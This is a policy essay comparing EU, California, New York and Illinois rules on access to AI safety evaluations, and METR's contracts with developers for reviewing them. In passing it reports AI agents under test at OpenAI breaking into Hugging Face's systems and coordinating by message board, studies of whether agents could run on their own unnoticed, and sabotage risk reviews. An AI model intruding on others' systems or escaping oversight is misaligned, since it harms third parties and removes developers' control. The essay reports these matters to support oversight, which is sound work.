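The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a group presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do something harmful. They must document the results and, if asked, give them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

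A Code of Practice explains in more detail how to do this. Developers can sign it to demonstrate that they comply with the Act (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must find another way to show that it meets them.

Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer sends the AI Office a model report by the time it launches the model in the EU, though a short extension is possible. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to systemic risks and explain the tasks, the scoring and how the testers got the model to perform at its best. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the developer must supply more on request. The developer can't redact the AI Office's copy unless a national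 security law requires it.

These samples are raw data, which makes the model report closer to a study report than to a study summary, but five is a small number. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can break into computer networks by setting it 40 tasks and letting it try each one ten times. The model succeeds in 92 of the 400 attempts, or 23%, but eight of those successes happened only because the testers had left the answer in a file. Five transcripts chosen at random from the 400 have about a 10% chance of including one of those eight. With 100 transcripts the chance is about 90%, so the AI Office's right to ask for more is important.

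Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request. A developer can argue and delay, but it has no legal right to block the Commission's access.

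The public has much weaker rights. A developer that has signed the code publishes a summary of the model report only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The developer makes the initial decision about both whether publication is necessary and what to remove. EFSA must publish an application and then rule on each confidentiality claim, but the AI Office has no equivalent duty. The Act itself requires developers to publish a summary of their training material, but not of their safety results.

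A computer scientist could ask the Commission for a model report under Regulation 1049/2001, the law used to obtain the glyphosate cancer studies. She would probably have a harder time than the people who requested those studies, because a test of network hacking doesn't concern emissions into the environment. Article 78 of the AI Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code. The Commission could refuse to release some passages on grounds of public security, which the access law doesn't allow a public interest in disclosure to override. It would still have to release any parts of the report that no exception covers.

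### What California makes public

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must each publish a "frontier AI framework", a policy explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that helps make weapons such as biological ones, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

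When one of these developers releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it did under its framework and their results. It must also say how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card is enough if it contains this information.

SB 53 doesn't list any tests that a developer must run. The developer writes the framework that determines which assessments count. If a researcher at the company tries an unplanned experiment and gets an alarming result, the reporting rule doesn't clearly require the company to mention it. EU pesticide law is stricter because it also covers studies that nobody asked for. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to notify officials of their studies, so officials have no list of evaluations to check the card against.

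The law partly addresses this problem by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that publishes reassuring results from one hacking test and conceals alarming results from another could break this rule, but no one could enforce it without first finding out about the concealed test.

A developer can redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. No official reviews the redactions in advance. The state's attorney general can sue over a document that doesn't comply, and a court would presumably decide whether the redaction was necessary.

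I suspect these rules will have little effect on system cards, because the law requires only summaries. A developer can condense a 300-page internal write-up to five pages, leaving out nearly everything, and have no redactions to justify. In the Pigment Violet 29 case, readers could at least see that some 330 pages of the BASF study were missing.

California law entitles the state's Office of Emergency Services to only a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that a developer uses internally. The developer sends a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The legislature reasoned that they may contain information that could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident.

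That exemption matters most for models that never leave the company. The duty to publish begins when a developer makes a model available to others for use, so the public gets no report on a dangerous model that stays in the laboratory. The EU's new rules on chemicals have a similar gap, since a study's notification stays secret if the company drops the product.

SB 53 gives officials no express right to demand the complete evaluation, although the attorney general might be able to obtain it through a lawsuit. An employee may be a better source. The law protects staff responsible for managing these risks if they tell the attorney general about a substantial danger or a breach of the law, and it forbids contracts that would stop them. Such a report could reveal a result that the company left out, but only if someone is willing to risk their career.

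Three months before SB 53 became law, a group of experts convened by the governor recommended more checking than the law requires. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would publish information about their models and there would be strong ways to verify their claims independently. California adopted the publication requirements and the whistleblower protections. But a developer only has to say how far it used outside evaluators, and one that used none can say so.

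### The access that New York gave up

New York's governor signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), that version would have required large developers to have their safety protocols independently audited every year and to publish a redacted report of each audit. They would also have had to give the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to the unredacted protocols.

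The governor had meanwhile negotiated changes with lawmakers. She signed them in March 2026, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets out the amendment, which replaced the earlier text with one that closely follows California's. As in California, developers publish summaries and can redact on the same grounds. The operative sections on transparency and reporting no longer require the audit or give officials the right to see unredacted protocols.

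New York kept or added a few provisions that California lacks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, will run the scheme. A developer needs the office's agreement to report on its internal models less often than every three months, whereas in California it only has to tell the state. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while California's is $1 million for each violation.

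None of this helps an outside reader much. The reports on internal models and incidents are exempt from public records requests, and only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. A scientist who believes a developer has hidden a test result can complain to officials, but the act gives her no right to force the developer to release it.

The penalties are also much smaller than the EU's. A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, while New York's maximum for a repeat violation is $3 million. Such a company could easily lose more than that in sales by publishing an embarrassing result. But it may fear a lawsuit by the attorney general more than the penalty, because a lawsuit would attract publicity and might force it to produce its records.

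### An auditor in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The duty to hire an auditor starts in 2028 under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, often called SB 315.

The auditor gets access to all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid copying, removal or note-taking. These conditions resemble those in the glyphosate reading room in Brussels, but they should hinder the auditor less, because the auditor can see everything relevant, ask the developer's staff for an explanation and come back the next day. A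 ban on notes would still make it hard to check hundreds of numbers.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example also ran its 400 hacking attempts with better software tools, and the model's success rate rose from 23% to 41%, but the developer's system card gives only the lower figure. Readers of the card couldn't discover the omission, but an auditor could by comparing the card with the internal records. If the framework required the developer to test the model with the best tools available and the omission was material, the auditor would have to describe it as a deviation and give the developer's reasons for it.

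The audit has a narrower purpose than a regulator's review of a pesticide. The auditor reports on whether the developer "substantially complied" with the act's rules on frameworks, publication and misleading statements, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor doesn't decide whether the model is safe enough to release, so a developer could get a good report by perfectly following a weak framework.

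Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The developer redacts the report itself, on the same grounds as in California, and must describe and justify what it removes. It keeps the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

The act lets state officials request access to the audit report, but they too get it only "with redactions". Oddly, it also exempts any unredacted audit reports that officials hold from public records requests, although no provision requires the developer to hand one over. A pesticide company can hide parts of a study from the public but not from EPA. Giving AI developers more protection than that would be hard to defend, since the state can keep a document confidential as well as an auditor can.

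In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for independent audits of this kind. They think public documents can't create justified trust on their own, because many details are properly confidential and take an expert to interpret. They would publish summaries or redacted reports, as Illinois does, but give the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. They also warn that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its model. An annual audit could therefore describe a model that hardly anyone still uses, unless the developer adds reviews when it makes major changes.

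The developer chooses and pays the auditor, much as a pesticide company chooses its laboratory. The Illinois act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the findings. But an auditor who writes a harsh report may not be hired the following year. The act lacks two safeguards that Brundage and colleagues recommend: standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and an official body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

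It also isn't clear who will do the audits. The act calls for audits that meet "generally accepted auditing standards", but Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complain that it "describes a profession that does not exist". They add that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the law. Firms have about 18 months between the signing and the first audits to recruit people who understand both auditing and AI models, which may not be enough time.

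### Federal law and the White House accord

A federal law could replace much of this. California's act does not apply where federal law overrides it. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard instead of its own rules if the standard required an equivalent independent audit and met other conditions. Developers therefore could not use a weaker federal reporting scheme to avoid the audit unless Congress overrode the state law.

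The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 gives the public no right to see an audit or an evaluation. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

### What a system card can leave out

The American laws require only summaries, though California and Illinois encourage fuller disclosure. Most of the detail in a system card is therefore voluntary. The hypothetical hacking test shows how much a developer could leave out of a card under California's rules.

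| Part of the record | What the card gives | Does California require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model is dangerous | A conclusion: below the developer's threshold | Yes, in summary, if the framework calls for the assessment |
| Success rate | A number: 23% | It requires a summary of the results, but doesn't say that this must include a number |
| Work by outside evaluators | One sentence | Yes, the extent of their involvement |
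| The 40 tasks and the scoring rules | A general description | No |
| The eight successes that relied on a leaked answer | Nothing | Not expressly |
| The second run, with a 41% success rate | Nothing | Only if it was part of an assessment under the framework, or if leaving it out makes the card misleading |
| The 400 transcripts | Nothing | No |

A reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell whether the model was far below the threshold or just under it. The 23% figure is more useful, particularly if the developer publishes the equivalent figure for its previous model. But it still depends on how hard the tasks were, how much help the model got and which attempts counted as successes. Excluding the eight leaked answers lowers the rate to 21% and makes the model look slightly safer, while including the second run makes it look much more dangerous. An honest developer could mistakenly count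 the leaked answers or leave out the second run, and a reader would need the tasks and transcripts to notice.

Brundage and colleagues say that public information about advanced models rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation. Readers can rarely tell from it whether the conclusions hold more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. When outside evaluators get private access, the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work, usually through contracts that the public can't read.

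Developers have good reasons to leave some things out of a card. Complete transcripts of successful attacks could help a criminal, and publishing the tasks could let developers train future models on the answers, which would ruin the test. Neither reason applies to the number of attempts, the success rate with different tools or the number of results the developer excluded, all of which could fit in a few lines.

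A more detailed report is feasible, because developers that sign the EU's code already have to prepare one for the AI Office. Publishing a version without the dangerous passages would take some staff time but require no new tests.

### How much the frameworks promise

The value of the American reporting duties depends on the quality of the developers' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria they had adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

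These scores measure developers' written promises, not how completely they report their results, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The researchers had to use some judgement in scoring, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. It may be unfair to expect AI companies to match the nuclear industry, which has decades of practice.

A company that matched the best of the 12 developers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. At least one developer has already committed to each of those practices, so the low scores aren't only a result of an unrealistic standard. On risk analysis and evaluation, the part closest to safety testing, even this hypothetical company would score only 39%, which suggests that the whole industry is weak there.

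Vague wording is a particular problem for disclosure. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. If a developer promises in its framework to run a hacking test "as appropriate" and then skips it, the developer has probably not broken its promise. It also has no result to summarise, and an auditor has little to object to.

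The laws may encourage vague frameworks. California, New York and Illinois can all penalise a developer for failing to comply with its own framework, so a lawyer would be tempted to remove any precise promise that the company might miss. Developers must publish and justify any material change to their framework within 30 days, which makes it harder to weaken a promise quietly. The rule is useful because the researchers found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, but it doesn't prevent a framework from being vague from the start.

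A legislature could fix this by listing a few results that every large developer must report, such as success rates on certain kinds of dangerous task with safeguards on and off. Pesticide regulators do this with their lists of required studies. But AI models, unlike the rats used in pesticide studies, change a lot from year to year, so a test that was informative in 2026 might be far too easy by 2028. The list would need frequent revision, and New York's new office, which has the power to make rules, might be better placed to do that than a legislature.

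### The five points of control under the new rules

The five points are the same ones at which a pesticide company can control access to a study.

| Point of control | EU, for developers that sign the code | California, and New York from 2027 | Illinois, with audits from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | The AI Office gets the model report and can demand more | Officials get summaries about internal models and reports of serious incidents | The same, plus a redacted audit report; the auditor sees the full records it reasonably needs |
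| Confidentiality claims | No redactions for the AI Office, apart from national security law; the developer edits any public summary | The developer redacts and must give reasons; the attorney general can sue | The same, and the auditor can compare the published text with the original |
| Timing | The AI Office gets the report by the EU launch, or soon after; no general date for the public | The public gets summaries by release; nothing if the developer never releases the model | The same, and the audit report within 30 days after the developer receives it |
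| Form | Full results and sample transcripts for the AI Office; at most a summary for the public | Summaries | Summaries in machine-readable form, and a redacted audit report |
| Conditions of use | Officials must protect trade secrets | No special limits on readers of published documents | No special limits on those readers; the developer can restrict the auditor's copying and notes |

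## Who decides what outside AI evaluators may see and publish

From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo an outside audit. Until then, in most cases, outside evaluators can see a developer's internal records only if it agrees, so a contract sets the terms of access, as statutes do for pesticide studies. The contract determines what the evaluator may read, whether the developer sees the report before the public does, what the developer may cut, and whether it can block publication. An evaluator that dislikes the terms can refuse them, but it can't go to court for the records, whereas a toxicologist can if EFSA refuses to give her a study.

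Outside evaluators have typically tested a version of the model over the internet, without seeing the systems in which the developer builds and uses it, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has had more access than this at several developers. It describes its terms with them in many of its reports, so readers can follow how those terms changed.

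### Reports that needed the company's approval

Some of METR's earlier arrangements required it to submit certain evaluation reports to the company for review and approval, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This gave the company a veto that readers would have trouble noticing, because they wouldn't know a blocked report existed.

A milder arrangement applied in 2025, when Anthropic invited METR to review its report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the company's work or anyone else's. No law required the report. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) call it practice for obligations that the company's own safety policy might later impose.

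On 20 August 2025, a small METR team received the full text of Anthropic's sabotage risk report and a copy with the company's proposed redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what else the team saw, including an unredacted draft of the company's internal review and samples of test data. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, so that it could compare their accounts with those answers. By the time it published, METR had managed to interview one employee, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies.

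The checklist was still useful. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure might teach a model to leave out its real reasons. METR asked for details, which an outsider with only the public version wouldn't have known to do. Anthropic then looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

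Anthropic also asked METR to say publicly what kind of material the redactions removed, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were good, whether they struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether any affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions small, marked in the right places and justified on balance. Only two mattered to its own assessment. One was an estimate of how far Anthropic had scaled up the "effective compute" behind Opus 4, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as extra computing power. The other was details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this evidence, and the published report states that METR received both.

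This gives readers more than they usually get from a redacted pesticide study, where they have to guess what was removed. But METR was under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic had to see its review before publication. METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check only for leaked secrets and not change the conclusions. Anthropic changed nothing, so the arrangement worked, but an informal understanding would give a harsher review little protection.

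The review also shows how a company benefits from seeing criticism early. An earlier version listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three and nine, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. The fixes improved the company's report, but the public read a review of the corrected work and couldn't judge how careful the first attempt had been.

METR dealt with this in its next two reviews, which covered Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Both were published in March 2026, one for the version of 11 February and one for a revision METR had received on 3 March. METR recommends that readers use the first, because it covers the report as METR originally received it. As before, METR had seen the unredacted text.

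METR did the same in May for the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. This time it concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Among other things, Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

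An evaluator can therefore read a company's confidential material and still publish a finding that the company's argument is inadequate. The May review was a fairly easy test of this, since METR accepted the conclusion and criticized only the argument for it. A review that found a model too dangerous to use would be a much harder test.

### Four companies and a silent exit

In the Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR asked whether AI agents inside the leading companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including the raw text of its reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI.

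METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report, which did not need any company's approval. It gave the companies a draft a week before publication, and in response to their comments made minor edits for accuracy and added some information.

METR calls this a meaningful improvement on the old review-and-approval terms, and it was. METR is also unusually frank about what it gave up. A company could leave the exercise silently and for any reason until it had approved any of its information for publication. On that schedule, a company could have read its private report, disliked it and left. Readers who see four names on the report can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out.

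Each company could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR noted these cuts only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. The statement at the top of the report that the companies redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions therefore depends on METR's judgement of what is important.

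METR's need to stay on good terms with the companies also affected the text. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any careful author would do much the same, so readers probably lost little. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. Readers lost more from this, because a customer or legislator reading about four rival companies would want to know which was doing worst.

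### Evaluators inside the building

In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the developer with access similar to its staff's. They can question the people who run a system, compare the answers with the documents, and ask for more information when something looks odd. The developer can keep its most sensitive records on its own machines.

The first of these took place at Anthropic in March 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues. One METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR says a member of Anthropic's staff initiated the test, which was a one-off with a follow-up only tentatively planned. Outsiders learn little from such an arrangement about the months before and after, and a company could in principle invite evaluators only when it expected a good result.

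The second was at OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI allowed two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access in detail.

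METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request, and OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation would cover. The questions were about the agents, such as what they had done and how they had reasoned. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation, and its plans to fix the problem. METR could therefore report at length on how the agents behaved, but it had no mandate to say whether OpenAI had taken reasonable precautions.

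OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The visit was supposed to last two days. After METR pointed out in its drafts that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days in all, and supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300.

METR could check whether this larger set was reasonably complete because OpenAI had given it a copy of an improvised message board where the agents had left each other messages. METR drew 100 of the messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this check, it concluded that it had the vast majority of the relevant activity. Mie and Rudén used similar reasoning when they checked European pesticide applications against EPA's files. Both checks required a second set of records that the data's owner hadn't compiled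 for that purpose.

The team also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and said its own researchers couldn't use either. It couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure directly, so it had to ask for each dataset. The agreed questions didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

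METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the transcripts, most of which were far too long for three people to read in six days. This doesn't look much like a bribe, since METR used the models for the work itself. But it means that the evaluators read much of the evidence with the help of a model made by the company under investigation, and METR says that such AI analysis was often unreliable.

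OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed 30 direct quotations in the public report, so METR paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. This is a decent way to redact, because readers get the substance and can see which words are METR's.

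METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. It says that while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, it was aware that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that it misreported a fact. But its opening statement that OpenAI redacted nothing else important covers only missing information and would not cover a softer tone.

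### What the chief executives promised in September

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues write that under the plan an outside team would have ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

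Amodei's plan resembles the system at American nuclear power plants, where the regulator stations at least two resident inspectors. But an AI company can end a voluntary arrangement, while a plant's owner can't remove the inspectors.

METR has published several pieces of work since the promises. METR's *Updates* lists an October review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, and an account of three weeks that a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR published a further assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, says that this assessment began well before the September commitment and is separate from it. The assessment therefore isn't evidence of how the promised arrangement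 works.

The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also distinguishes the November project from a METR investigation of hacking incidents involving AI agents. Anthropic has disclosed three such incidents of its own, but METR had listed no report on them by 5 November. The list doesn't show whether an inquiry is under way.

Charnock and colleagues' version of "employee-like access" would give evaluators the same access as staff who do similar work. The developer would grant further requests by default and give a specific reason for any refusal. It could still restrict what evaluators take off its premises, for example by banning copies or having lawyers review the evaluators' notes. But Charnock and colleagues warn that too much control over notes could undermine the evaluators' independence. If the company's lawyers decide which notes evaluators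 can keep, they also influence what evaluators can report.

### Missing evidence from eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the November assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff, and had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to three times.

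Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. The report opens by disclosing that METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to keep secret.

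One of the losses was the analysis of bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data, that might slow the company down. The blogger thezvi complained about this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months but isn't confident in that conclusion, and that it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the project. Readers can't find out why METR kept changing its mind.

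McCandlish defended the cuts, accepting that they make it harder for others to check METR's work. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying (ETV Bharat reproduces his post). This argument is stronger for AI than for pesticides. EPA can let a rival company read a rat study and still refuse to count it in that company's application, but an AI developer that learns a rival's research method can use it without anyone's permission.

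The argument supports keeping the methods secret, but it doesn't establish who should decide which passages reveal a method. Readers also lose more than usual from these redactions, because a second opinion helps most when evidence is ambiguous. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. A second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality could review the evidence without any competitor seeing it.

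On the same day METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August 2026 report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low as of 15 July, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That conclusion was published even though Anthropic can hardly have welcomed it and had the same right to redact non-public information as in the main assessment.

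| METR's work | What it could see | What the company could do to the published text | What METR told readers about cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report review, October 2025 | Anthropic's full report, its internal review and answers to questions | Review it before publication | Its opinion of the cuts in Anthropic's report |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Four companies' best internal models and answers to questions | Redact or anonymise its own information; leave silently, up to a point | Only the cuts that METR thought highly relevant |
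| OpenAI investigation, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board, but not the main model | Redact anything non-public except the scope and terms | Whether important information was missing |
| Anthropic assessment, November 2026 | Internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models; staff interviews | Redact anything non-public | That Anthropic had cut most of the key evidence, with a table of what was affected |

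The companies have given up some control over METR's conclusions but still have a great deal over its evidence. That control matters more as METR gets deeper access to a company, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public.

### Narrower grounds for redaction

Amodei's September essay proposed a tighter rule on redaction. As Charnock and colleagues summarise it, a developer could redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but couldn't remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. In the November assessment, which Anthropic had set up earlier, the company had the broader right to redact anything non-public.

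In the hypothetical hacking test from the previous section, the developer's system card gives a success rate of 23%, and an embedded evaluator finds a second run in which better tools raised it to 41%. Under the broad right, the developer can remove the 41% figure because it isn't public. Under Amodei's rule, the developer has to justify removing it on one of the four grounds, most obviously "commercially sensitive".

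Much depends on what that phrase means. A description of the better tools might help a rival, so cutting it is fair. Publishing the 41% figure would mainly put off customers and worry regulators. The US Supreme Court made this distinction in the Monsanto case, holding that a company whose sales fall because a study reveals harmful side effects has not lost a trade secret. A contract could apply the same test and limit commercial redactions to information a competitor could use.

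The AI Evaluator Forum, which has endorsed embedded assessments, sets minimum conditions for evaluators. They should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developers they assess and payments that depend on the result. These conditions protect the evaluator's judgement, but they don't by themselves secure publication of the 41%, because an evaluator with full editorial control may still be unable to write about evidence the developer has cut.

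Charnock and colleagues combine the two approaches. The evaluator gives the developer a draft and a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions on narrow grounds. The time limit stops the developer from delaying the report. The OECD similarly advises laboratories to set a deadline for a sponsor's comments. The evaluator keeps editorial control and tells readers whether any redaction is material to its conclusions. If the two sides still disagree about a finding, they can publish the disagreement with the report.

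Charnock and colleagues want a detailed report of this kind at least every quarter, with the evidence and reasoning as well as the conclusions. The developer would publish its own response, saying which recommendations it will adopt and why it rejects the others. A detailed report takes longer to negotiate than a summary because it gives the developer more to dispute, and this may deter some developers. But outsiders can't examine the evidence behind a summary.

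A note on materiality would help in the hacking example. The evaluator couldn't print the 41%, but it could say that the developer had removed a result important to the evaluator's conclusion, so journalists and officials would know what to ask about. The proposal is weaker at resolving disputes. If the developer and the evaluator disagree about whether a number is commercially sensitive, someone has to decide. For pesticides in Europe, EFSA decides and a court can overrule it. A voluntary contract would have to name an arbitrator, and a developer might refuse to sign it.

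### An exit clause that leaves a trace

Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let the developer block publication of the findings altogether. The public would still learn that the review had taken place, when it happened and what it was for. Under the silent exit in METR's pilot, the developer could hide even the fact that there had been a review.

The argument for the clause is that it gets more developers to take part. A company that has never let outsiders into its systems doesn't know what they will find and may worry about lawsuits or bad press. Its lawyers may agree to the review if the company can stop publication in the worst case. The evaluators would still report problems to the company privately, so it could fix them. For a first trial in a new area, that may be more useful than a stricter contract that no company will sign.

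One objection to the clause is that developers would use it when the findings were bad, which is when the public most needs them. Suppose ten developers consider a review. Without the clause, six agree and the public gets six reports. With it, all ten agree but three later block their findings, so the public gets seven reports and three notices without findings. That is one more report, and four more companies have learned about their own weaknesses. But the three missing reports are probably among the worst, so the seven published ones make the industry look safer than it is.

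Readers can partly correct for this because the notices name the three companies. If people assume that a blocked report contained bad results, a developer with middling results has a reason to publish them. A developer that withdraws without a public notice faces no such pressure. Assuming the worst can be unfair, since a developer might block a report over a real dispute about secrets, but the developer could then say so.

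A developer can also benefit from the clause without using it. If its staff merely mention the possibility during an argument over a redaction or a harsh sentence, the evaluator has to weigh that passage against losing the whole report, which weakens its editorial control. METR has acknowledged setting a relatively high bar for which redactions it pushed back on in its 2026 pilot, where companies could leave silently up to a certain point.

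A bare notice can also mislead people. Charnock and colleagues point out that readers may take the existence of a review as evidence that the developer's practices were adequate. A system card could truthfully mention an outside review whose findings no one is allowed to read, and many customers would be reassured. The notice should at least include the fact that the developer blocked the findings.

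The argument for the clause is strongest for a first pilot and weakens with each repeat, because the developer then knows roughly what to expect. A contract could also let the developer withdraw only before the evaluator delivers its first draft. That would protect a developer that had second thoughts about access, but it would be too late to withdraw over the draft's findings. Charnock and colleagues leave the clause out of their recommendations and call for guarantees that developers can't block publication.

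### Who else could receive the findings

Findings withheld from the public could still go to someone with power over the developer. The pilot at Anthropic seems to have had no formal procedure for this, although the company acted quickly on some serious findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend that every report go to a named senior employee responsible for safety, and that serious or unresolved concerns go on to the board or a similar body. They would also let evaluators report the most serious cases to a government body, with few redactions, as such assessments mature.

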